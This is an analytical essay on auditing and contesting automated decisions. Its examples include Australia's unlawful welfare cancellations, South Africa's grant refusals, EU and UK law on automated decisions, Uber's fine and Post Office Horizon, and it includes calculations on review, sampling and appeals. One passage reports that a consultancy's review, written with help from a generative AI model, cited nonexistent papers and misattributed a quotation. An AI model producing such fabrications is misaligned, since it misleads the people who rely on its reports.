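Complaints did not reveal the fault either. Welfare groups had warned about the automation since 2018, but a person who lost a payment could hardly tell that an official should have considered their circumstances and had not. DEWR had a better opportunity to find the fault in April 2020, when its IT staff discovered another error, which kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The department did not release a fix until August 2023. A three-year delay in fixing a known error is reason enough to examine the whole system. External lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else.

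A set date is the simplest trigger for a review, but operators can miss it. The system usually keeps running if they do, whereas under scheduled expiry it stops unless somebody renews it.

Suppose a review is due every year. The operator actually holds it with probability $q$, and a review that takes place finds an existing fault with probability $d$. If the system runs on after a missed review, the fault lasts for an average of

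$$\frac{1}{qd}$$

reviews. With expiry, the fault survives only if somebody holds the review and overlooks it, so the average falls to

$$\frac{1}{1-q(1-d)}.$$

If $q$ and $d$ are both one half, that is four years without expiry and one year and four months with it. If the operator never misses a review, both are two years. Expiry therefore protects people against missed reviews but not against bad ones. DEWR would probably have renewed the automatic cancellations in 2023, because both agencies thought they were lawful.

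Expiry also stops good systems. In the same example, a system with no faults would shut down in half of all years because nobody had reviewed it. This might be acceptable for a penalty but would be disastrous for the system that pays the benefit or keeps the water tank full. The operator can avoid much of this damage by attaching the expiry date only to the harmful action, so that automatic cancellations lapse on that date but payments continue.

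The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for people using online employment services, but it set no deadline and let penalties continue in the meantime. After a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier unlawful scheme for automated debt recovery, DEWR delayed the framework so that it would match whatever rules the whole government adopted. More than four years after the Act, DEWR was still considering responses to a draft it had consulted on in September 2026. If the default had been that automatic penalties were allowed only while the safeguards were in force, DEWR would have had to finish the safeguards or suspend the penalties.

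### Who reviews the system, and what they can see

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the framework's software between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte did not run the system, but the department chose the firm, paid it and set the scope of its work. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) explains that the review left out Services Australia's systems and all human decision-making. But in the unlawful cancellations, an official at Services Australia recorded a failure and software acted on it. A review should cover every step of a decision, from the first record to the last payment, in every organisation involved.

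The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, could examine both agencies without being asked. But an ombudsman can only recommend changes, and has to learn of a problem first. DEWR briefed the Ombudsman's office in late November 2024, about fourteen months after its lawyers told it about the problem.

Access to the code was of limited help. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), programmers had repeatedly bypassed the system's rules engine with hard-coded fixes, which left thousands of lines of duplicate and conflicting code. There was no design register or map linking rules to code, so even a small change meant tracing its effects by hand through several databases. Deloitte partly blamed the lack of a dedicated maintenance budget. A reviewer of such a system also needs logs that record, for each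 decision, the input, the version of the rule, the output and any action by an official. If a supplier holds these logs, the operator has to secure access to them in the contract.

The review itself then needed correcting. In emails published by DEWR (2025), a journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte attributed to a judge but that did not appear in the court's orders. The report also cited academic papers that did not exist. Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its US$290,000 fee. According to Fortune (2025), the revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model to help write the report. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR replaced both of the review's documents on 26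 September 2025.

The Ombudsman investigated separately and also concluded that the system left no room for discretion, so the most important findings do not depend on Deloitte alone. The description of the code rests mainly on Deloitte's technical work and interviews and deserves a little more caution, although the department has accepted the substance and is acting on it. An operator can reduce the risk of relying on one reviewer by having somebody else check a sample of the reviewer's evidence before publication.

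### Four tests

A reviewer should first test *whether the code matches current law*. This means breaking the relevant section into the questions that somebody has to answer and finding where the system records each answer. For a third failure in the Penalty Zone, the result would have looked like this:

| Question under the law after April 2022 | Where the system recorded the answer |
|---|---|
| Has the person persistently failed to meet their obligations? | In the history of demerits and penalties |
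| Did they have a reasonable excuse? | In the official's entry |
| Is cancellation an appropriate response? | Nowhere |

As a second check, a reviewer could use the logs to count the people who had no reasonable excuse for a third failure but kept their payment. The law now allowed this outcome but the software prevented it, so a count of zero after several hundred cases would have been suspicious.

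Deloitte found no sign that anyone had ever designed the system to allow discretion. It also examined three faults that the department had published, which together affected at least 1,326 people. Two of them dated from the original design in 2018, and in both cases the program was working as its programmers had intended. Ordinary software testing checks whether a program follows its specification, so it would have missed these two faults.

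The second test measures *error rates*. The reviewer draws a random sample of decisions, has a qualified person decide each case without seeing the system's answer, and counts the differences. A system can make errors even if none appear in the sample. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches roughly $3/n$. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%. Deloitte put the number of people whose payments were suspended in the last quarter of 2024 at about 195,000, so a 1% error rate would affect nearly 2,000 people.

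Sampling all decisions together can also hide a fault that affects only one kind. If that quarter was typical, there were more than 1,700 suspensions for every unlawful cancellation, and a random sample of 300 would probably have contained no cancellations. A separate sample of 20 cancellations would have been far more useful, because every one had the same defect. Appeals and reversals give some further evidence, but only about decisions that somebody looked at again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of the two reports, found that providers' decisions were overturned at a high rate.

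The third test checks for *change over time*, because repairs to software can introduce new errors. When DEWR's technical staff fixed the errors that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, they introduced one that wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The standard protection is regression testing, in which staff rerun a fixed set of cases after every change and investigate any answer that differs. Deloitte attributed the new error partly to shortcomings in how the department had followed its own regression-testing procedures. However, rerunning old cases would not have caught the unlawful cancellations, because the software kept giving the same answer after the law changed in April 2022. Somebody therefore has to update the expected answers and rerun the cases whenever the law changes, even if nobody has touched the code.

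The fourth test covers *effects on the people subject to the system*, including effects of decisions that follow the rules. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies unlawfully cancelled, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the last stage without an accepted excuse, so the over-representation of First Nations people must have arisen earlier, perhaps when providers recorded failures or when officials assessed people's capability and excuses. A reviewer would have to compare the groups at each of those stages to find the cause.

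The size of the loss matters too, because few job seekers whose payment was cancelled could wait for the next annual review. A single job seeker's ordinary payment was well below A$978 a fortnight, the poverty line for a single adult that the Ombudsman cites, and cancellation took away at least four weeks of it.

### Deciding, and checking that the decision took effect

DEWR heard in September 2023 that the cancellations might be unlawful and took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice. It received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary paused cancellations for persistent failures on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, and the final advice arrived that September. The department did not publicly announce the pause at the time. In a note with its November statistics, it said that the problem had appeared in July and that it had "immediately stopped" the cancellations, which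 is hard to reconcile with the earlier warning.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023 but thought it had enough information to do so by March 2024. If the 985 unlawful decisions were spread evenly over the period, roughly 350 came after the lawyers' warning and about 130 after the draft advice. Job seekers bore the risk of error while DEWR waited for certainty, whereas a pause would have moved that risk to the government, which could have imposed the delayed penalties later if they turned out to be lawful. When wrongly continuing would do much more harm than wrongly pausing, an operator should pause on a reasonable suspicion and finish the legal work afterwards.

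On 24 September 2024 the department also paused cancellations under section 42AM, which covered people whose payments were already suspended and who did not "reconnect" with their provider within four weeks. The system nevertheless cancelled another 45 people's payments.

The September pause failed, not the July one. The main text of the first Ombudsman report can suggest otherwise, because it mentions the July pause and then 45 further cancellations "after the Secretary's decision". A footnote explains that all 45 fell under section 42AM. Deloitte gives the same account and places them in the last quarter of 2024, after the September pause. The department's own monitoring found the problem, but only after people had lost money. The department blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks.

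After a decision to pause an automated action, people still have to change the software or intercept its output. The operator can check that they have done so by counting how often the action occurs each day, which should be zero. It can also submit a test case that would previously have triggered the action and ask someone outside the responsible team to confirm that nothing happens. Letters and manuals need checking too. In February 2025, seven months after the July pause, Services Australia was still warning people that their payments might be cancelled if they failed again.

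### How many people lost payments unlawfully

The figure of 964 covers only cancellations for persistent failures. In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported an analysis according to which more than 300,000 people had had their payments cancelled illegally. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites this in a footnote on concerns about section 42AM but does not adopt the number.

DEWR replied that October in its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, noting that it had contacted people up to four times over about four weeks before cancelling their payments. Many had stopped responding because they had found work or begun to study. In earlier data, a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later, and many may therefore have lost nothing.

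This reply concerns harm and does not show that the decisions were lawful, since a cancellation can be unlawful even if the person no longer needed the money. The department could also be right about most people while many others still needed the payment. If only a tenth of 300,000 people had needed it, that would be 30,000, more than thirty times the official count for persistent failures. The Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026), a statement by an Australian political party, argues that someone who has been silent for four weeks may be in hospital or have just lost their home. The department's description and the Greens' probably each fit some of the people involved. To find out how many fit each, the department would have to trace individuals, including those who did not answer its survey.

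DEWR at first decided to compensate only those of the 964 people who would have kept their payments under a lawful decision. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80 in total. In a second report published that month, the Ombudsman called this approach unfair because people had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused. Since October 2026, DEWR has been using its own data to invite the people most likely to be eligible to claim.

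### Pausing the framework and starting it again

The government set aside A$44 million at the end of 2025, largely for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026). In 2026 the news agency AAP reported that the system would be offline for several months for a major upgrade (Garbutt-Young, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*). DEWR's own statements describe a narrower change, in which it paused particular penalties one by one while job seekers still had to meet their obligations. Other suspensions continued through 2025, and ACOSS (2025), the national body for community welfare organisations, counted a million in a year.

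| Penalty | Paused | Restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 4 July 2024 | Expected early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Expected early 2027 |
| Reduction for persistent failures | 6 March 2025 | Expected early 2027 |
| Suspension for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | 26 October 2026 |
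| Cancellation for refusing work | 5 July 2025 | Expected early 2027 |

In August 2026, the department's new Secretary set out the conditions for restarting penalties (Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*). Each penalty would return only once the Secretary was satisfied that the software and the decision-making followed the law. The first two depended on testing, IT changes and better guidance for officials. The rest had to wait for safeguards that would involve a person in key parts of the decision and ensure officials used discretion where the law required it.

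The Greens replied that nothing in the statement gave them confidence in the system's legal foundations. They objected that providers, who have a financial incentive to push people into particular activities, would again be reporting failures, and that the department had announced no better way of monitoring providers. The Greens oppose the obligations themselves, so even a flawless system would not satisfy them. But their objection about providers is serious, because the Ombudsman had also found the department's oversight of them poor, and correct software will still penalise the wrong people if providers' reports are unreliable.

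The department has a good case that it has changed its approach. It kept cancellations for persistent failures off for more than two years and reversed the burden of proof, so the penalties stay off until somebody shows they are lawful. The weakness is that the Secretary is responsible for the system and also judges whether the evidence is good enough. Publishing the test cases, with the legally correct answer and the system's output for each, would let outsiders check that judgement. This is particularly important for section 42AM, because it is the first cancellation power to return, cancellations under it continued despite an earlier pause, and it has the largest disputed number of victims.

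### Australia's proposed law on automated decisions

Australia has no general law on how its federal agencies may automate decisions. The Attorney-General's Department counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automation, some with safeguards and some without. The department consulted on a common framework between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 the government listed such a framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

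Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* on 7 September 2026. According to the summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally prohibit them from automating discretionary judgements. OPAX lists the bill as before parliament, with no recorded votes. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to introducing safeguards, which can be true only if a framework still in development does not count as a commitment.

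A ban on automating discretion would have made the cancellations for persistent failures plainly illegal from April 2022, but they were illegal even without it, and both agencies thought they were legal. The bill's duty to assess risks might have helped more, if somebody had repeated the assessment when "must" became "may".

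## Appealing against an automated decision

Someone who has wrongly lost a payment needs the money before a review of the whole system is likely to finish. To appeal, the person first has to learn of the decision, find out why the operator made it and obtain evidence against it. Then someone with the power to reverse the decision has to consider the case, and the operator has to correct the error, preferably for everyone in the same position. An appeal can fail at any of these points, and the person may go without money throughout.

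### A grant refused because of a bank deposit

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month, almost 50% below the food poverty line. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that regulations in April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the automated decision as final. Software searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, although a deposit might be a short-term loan or money held for someone else.

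The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the fall to the new process. The totals do not show how many of the people who lost the grant were entitled to it, but a gap of more than 12 million is hard to explain by better detection alone.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, took the government to court in July 2023, joined by the campaign group #PayTheGrants. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. It found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. Appeals were also online-only, so people who had struggled to apply would struggle to challenge a refusal too. The government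 appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026.

A hypothetical application to a similar scheme can show what an appeal needs. Ruth has no income and applies for a grant of 400 a month. Her sister has just lent her 900 for a funeral. The software counts the deposit as income and rejects her application.

### Whether the law gives her a right to contest it

Most countries let people appeal against benefit decisions under ordinary administrative law, whether or not a computer made them. Data protection law adds rights that people can also use against lenders, employers and other private companies.

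Rijo explains in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only when an operator makes a decision about someone by automated processing alone and the decision affects that person legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. An operator cannot avoid the rule by having someone approve every output without checking it, because the EU's data protection authorities expect human involvement to be more than "a token review".

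Operators may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises the automation must itself provide suitable safeguards, so Ruth's protection would depend on how carefully her legislature had written them.

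The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. Schufa is a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise a rejected borrower might have been unable to challenge either company, because the lender had not calculated the score and the agency had not refused the loan.

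Article 22 may change, as the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn it from an individual right into a set of conditions under which operators may automate decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop this change. The Council settled its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The EU institutions had yet to negotiate with one another, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing article remained the law.

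The UK has already moved in the direction that the Commission proposed. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. They generally permit significant automated decisions if the operator provides safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions involving sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). These rules do not cover a decision in which a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced it.

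Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those mixed decisions. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can demand that the organisation clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to a reversal, and a simple program that looks for deposits might not count as AI. Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval that June to amendments that simplify parts of the Act. Anyone relying on Article 86 should check the amended dates for the type of system concerned.

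### Learning that a computer decided

Ruth at least knows about the refusal. Other people notice only that a payment or an interview invitation has not arrived, and they may never suspect that software was involved. Even those who do may not know their rights. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system made a decision about them.

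The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for how it cut off drivers between 2018 and 2022. The official summary is the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. The authority ruled that these were fully automated decisions, which the GDPR prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the reasoning was that no human took part in the decisions and that a driver with a blocked account could not accept rides or earn anything through the platform.

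Uber has stopped the practices but appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that its policies included human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the regulator. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

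The figure of 126 leaves out fraud suspensions and the other years, so it is a poor guide to the total. Uber's point about disputes is more relevant. If drivers could quickly reach someone who restored their accounts, the harm was smaller than the regulator suggests. But drivers can do this only after losing income, and only if the company has explained what happened. In this case, 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. The French authority received the complaint in 2020, and the decision came six years later.

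### What an explanation can prove

A useful refusal letter would tell Ruth that the software found a deposit of 900 on a particular date and counted it as income. If the letter said only that she "does not meet the income criteria", she would have to guess which of her circumstances to dispute.

The Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment of 27 February 2025 clarified how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. If the company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or a court rather than simply refuse. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency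 four weeks to supply the information.

The Court of Justice also suggested that an operator might satisfy the duty by telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Computer scientists call such a statement a counterfactual explanation, for example "you would have received the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". Counterfactuals are easy to produce and understand, and a company can supply them without revealing how its model works.

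Counterfactual explanations are much better at helping people reapply than at helping them contest a decision. Advice on reapplying has to concern things a person can change, such as savings or work experience, whereas evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as age or race. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. An employer that tells him only about the experience is telling the truth but concealing his grounds for complaint.

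Showing Kenji every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A model might accept him if he were a white man, but reject him if he were only white or only a man, so somebody has to test the characteristics in combination. With $k$ characteristics that each have one alternative value, the number of combinations to test is

$$2^k - 1.$$

That is 3 for two characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Even a damning result may not be enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected because of personality test results affected by his bipolar disorder. He also had to show that the disorder did not affect his work. He had job reports that supported this, but another applicant with the same test results might not.

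Freiesleben and colleagues identify a further limit of several standard methods of explaining a model, which is that they can expose a flaw in the model without showing that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This looks absurd, and the model is probably wrong about somebody in roughly her position, but it may still be right about her. Nearly every predictive model makes some mistakes, so a lender can accept the criticism and still refuse her the loan.

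### How much an appellant should have to show

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for an appellant's evidence: a *triggering standard* for making the operator look again, and an *overturn standard* for reversing the decision. A bank statement naming Ruth's sister as the sender should meet the first, and a signed loan agreement or a record of repayments might meet the second.

Operators can defeat appeals by requiring people to prove their case before they will open a file. The operator often holds the evidence that would settle the matter, such as the log of what the software read and the rule it applied. People who have to prove their case without that log may lose only because they cannot see it.

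Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision under the operator's own standards. One is *an incorrect record*, if a correct one would have changed the decision. To check this, the person needs to see their data and rerun the model with the corrected values.

*Overruling evidence* is relevant information that the model never considered. If detection software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes. Ruth's loan agreement counts as overruling evidence if the system accurately recorded "deposit: 900", but if it recorded "income: 900", the record was wrong. Either way, her appeal depends on a reviewer who can consider documents that the software has no field for.

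The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but decide some cases differently. Suppose a lender trains ten such models, and six refuse an applicant while four accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least four of the ten models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of deciding her case wrongly.

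This evidence seems better suited to triggering a review than to overturning a decision. The guaranteed chance of error equals the share of the smaller camp, so it cannot exceed 50%. The evidence shows that the decision depended partly on luck, but somebody still has to find out whether the applicant would repay. It would also not help Ruth, because every program with the same deposit rule would refuse her.

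Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already give people access to such evidence. The right to express a point of view could include submitting new documents, and the right to an explanation could include testing the model with different inputs. This is their interpretation of the GDPR. Operators could reasonably object that training extra models and answering individual queries would be expensive.

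### A right to test the system

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes making access to evidence a right in itself. He describes five ways people fail to contest a decision: they receive no reasons, receive reasons they cannot check, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a reviewer who has no published criteria, or win but never have the record corrected. Most explanation laws deal only with the absence of reasons.

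Stewart proposes letting people submit altered versions of their own cases to a test copy of the system to see whether the result changes. In his example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer would have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. Changing her name raises the score only to 0.58, which is still too low but could be grounds for appeal if it moved her far enough up the ranking.

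People would have 30 days to request access and could make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. The cap is meant to stop them from mapping the whole system and cheating it. It would also limit honest testing, since 50 queries are enough to test every combination of five two-valued characteristics (32) but not of six (64). Where openness could help criminals, as in fraud detection, licensed representatives would do the testing. Operators might program the test copy to behave better than the real system, as some car makers did with their cars in emissions tests, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

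He draws on 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. That one success came after California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits under public and legislative pressure. Good explanations made little difference. People with access succeeded about 93% of the time whatever explanation they had received, and all four people who received a detailed explanation but no access lost.

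These figures do not show that access causes people to win, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers tend to decline cases they cannot prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. In addition, one researcher classified all the cases, and in borderline ones counted a person as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases to begin with. The count of losing cases without access also differs slightly between two of the paper's tables. The stronger argument for the proposal is fairness, because someone who cannot examine the evidence against them cannot answer it.

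In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a score from risk-assessment software called COMPAS influenced a defendant's sentence in Wisconsin. He could not verify the score or compare it with those of similar defendants, but the state's Supreme Court upheld its use.

Ruth would gain less from Stewart's proposal than Maria would. She could remove the deposit from a test application and see the refusal change to an approval, but she already knows from her letter that the deposit was the reason. She needs someone to accept that a loan is not income.

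### When a court presumes that the computer was right

The rules of evidence may favour the operator even in court. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose, and the common-law presumption took its place.

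The presumption has a sensible purpose, since courts would waste a lot of time if every defendant could demand proof that an ordinary till or speed camera worked. Its dangers became clear in the cases about Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

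Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, defended himself without a lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000. He lost in 2007 and faced costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. He and the other subpostmasters had to find evidence of a fault in Horizon, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

In December 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose its problems to the defence. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

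The presumption was only part of the cause, because the Post Office also failed in its duty as a prosecutor to disclose material that might help the defence. The presumption made that failure far more damaging, since defendants without the logs had no evidence to rebut the presumption. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on changing the presumption in criminal cases.

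One reasonable change would be to keep the presumption for simple devices but withdraw it from complex software until the party relying on the software hands over its list of known errors and its record of changes. Appeals against administrative decisions could follow the same principle. If an agency will not show Ruth or her reviewer what the software read, the reviewer should not assume it read correctly.

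### While the appeal is pending

Uber drivers earned nothing from the platform while their accounts were inactive. Article 22 does not require an operator to suspend a decision while someone contests it, so a person who wins an appeal may already have missed three months' rent.

If a person already receives a payment, the simplest protection is to keep paying it until someone has decided the appeal. Ruth has no payment to continue, so she would need a temporary one. Suppose 1,000 people in her position appeal, the appeals take three months, and 800 succeed. If the agency pays nobody in the meantime, it withholds 960,000 from people who were entitled to the money, whereas paying everyone would give 240,000 to people who were not.

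Temporary payments during an appeal would probably attract weaker appeals. Even so, if more than half of appeals succeed, paying everyone who appeals leads to a smaller total error in payments than paying no one. Paying everyone may still be better at lower success rates, because an agency can often recover an overpayment, but back pay does not undo an eviction.

### A reviewer who can say yes

If the person who handles Ruth's appeal reruns the same bank search, the same deposit will appear and the appeal will fail. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the software's result and a reason to use it. PPC Land reports that draft guidance from the Dutch authority in March 2025 required people who assess algorithmic decisions to have real power to overrule them, and to use it when warranted. Kenya's data regulator adopted a similar rule in 2026 that a challenge must reach a human who can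 reverse the outcome.

When reviewers have authority but no criteria, one may accept a letter from Ruth's sister as proof of a loan while another insists on a notarised contract. Publishing rules on what counts as proof, along with anonymised past decisions, would let appellants know what to send and let others check whether reviewers treated appellants alike.

If Ruth's appeal succeeds, she should receive the grant from the date she would first have been paid. The agency also has to correct her record and notify any other body that received the wrong entry. If it only releases the money, next month's search may find another instalment from her sister and lead to another refusal, and Ruth could have to appeal every month.

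### What appeals leave uncorrected

Many people never appeal, which limits how much even an excellent procedure can achieve. Suppose a system refuses 100,000 applications and 10,000 of those refusals are wrong. If 10% of the wrongly refused people appeal and reviewers reverse 80% of their refusals, 800 people get the right result and 9,200 wrong refusals remain. If a publicity campaign raises the share who appeal to 30%, 2,400 succeed and 7,600 remain. In general, with $W$ wrong refusals, an appeal rate of $a$ and a success rate of $r$, the number left is

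$$W(1-ar).$$

If every wrongly refused person appealed, 2,000 wrong refusals would still remain, because reviewers miss a fifth of them.

Operators and their critics both tend to misread the share of appeals that succeed. An operator may present a low reversal rate as proof that its system is accurate, and a critic may cite a high one as proof that most refusals are wrong. The rate depends heavily on who appeals. In the example, 90,000 people were correctly refused. If reviewers reject all of their appeals, the same system with the same 10% error rate can produce very different figures:

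| Share of correctly refused people who appeal | Appeals in total | Refusals reversed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 9,200 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 800 | 42% | 9,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 800 | 73% | 9,200 |

A high reversal rate is compatible with a low error rate if people with hopeless cases seldom appeal, and with a very high error rate if most wrongly refused people give up.

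Medicare Advantage plans, which are private health plans that cover older and disabled Americans under the public Medicare programme, require doctors to get approval in advance for some treatments. The insurers decide these requests with a mix of fixed rules, software and staff. For 2023, the health policy organisation KFF counted 3.2 million full or partial denials. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

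About 306,000 denials were therefore overturned, just under 10% of the total. Nobody tested the 88% that went unappealed. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from roughly 10%, if all the unappealed ones were correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong, and the appeal statistics cannot narrow this range. Even the 10% is uncertain, because some appeals succeed after a doctor sends a missing document, and the insurer may have decided those cases correctly based on the documents it had.

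Only a random sample of refusals, including ones that nobody appealed, would show the error rate. But when four in five appeals succeed, many of the people who gave up would probably have had a reasonable chance, so the operator has good grounds to look at their cases too.

### One person's appeal or a rule for everyone

Someone might conclude from these numbers that individual appeals are a distraction and that regulators should make systems accurate instead. A repair that prevented half of the 10,000 errors would leave 5,000, and nobody would have to fill in a form. Correcting 5,000 errors through appeals with an 80% success rate would require 62.5% of the people wrongly refused to appeal.

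Regulators can also see patterns that no single appellant can. In one case Stewart describes, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission compared results across many applicants and found that iTutorGroup's hiring software systematically filtered out older people. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. Appeals also favour people with time, confidence and good advisers. In Stewart's cases, government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence every time, while most of those who failed to get any had less support.

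But regulation did not give Uber's drivers their income back. The Dutch authority's fine came four years after the period it covered and does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation. A regulator's statistics would not help Ruth either. An audit might find that 90% of refusals were correct, and the agency could cite that figure against her. Only she and her sister know what the 900 was for. However much the software improves, someone will still need to hear from people whose circumstances its designers did not foresee.

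Appeals correct more decisions when the operator uses them to find other errors. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals occurred because the software treated loans as income. After Ruth wins, the agency changes the rule, searches its records for similar deposits, and reopens and corrects all 4,000 cases. If 10% of the other 6,000 people appeal and 80% of them succeed, another 480 refusals are corrected. This leaves 5,520 wrong refusals instead of 9,200, although no more people have appealed.

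The agency can only do this if reviewers record why they reversed each decision, in categories specific enough to search. If a reviewer recorded Ruth's case as "deposit was a loan", the agency could trace it to the rule, but under "new evidence supplied" it would be lost among hundreds of unrelated cases. A sensible procedure would require the agency to examine all similar refusals after a small, fixed number of reversals for the same reason, and to publish its findings.

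An agency may resist such a duty because every reopened case costs money, and settling each appeal quietly is much cheaper. Somebody outside the agency should therefore be able to enforce the duty. A regulator or ombudsman could receive the reversal records directly and require the agency to reopen similar cases. In the most serious cases, a court may order the agency to stop using the system.

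## Human override in daily operation

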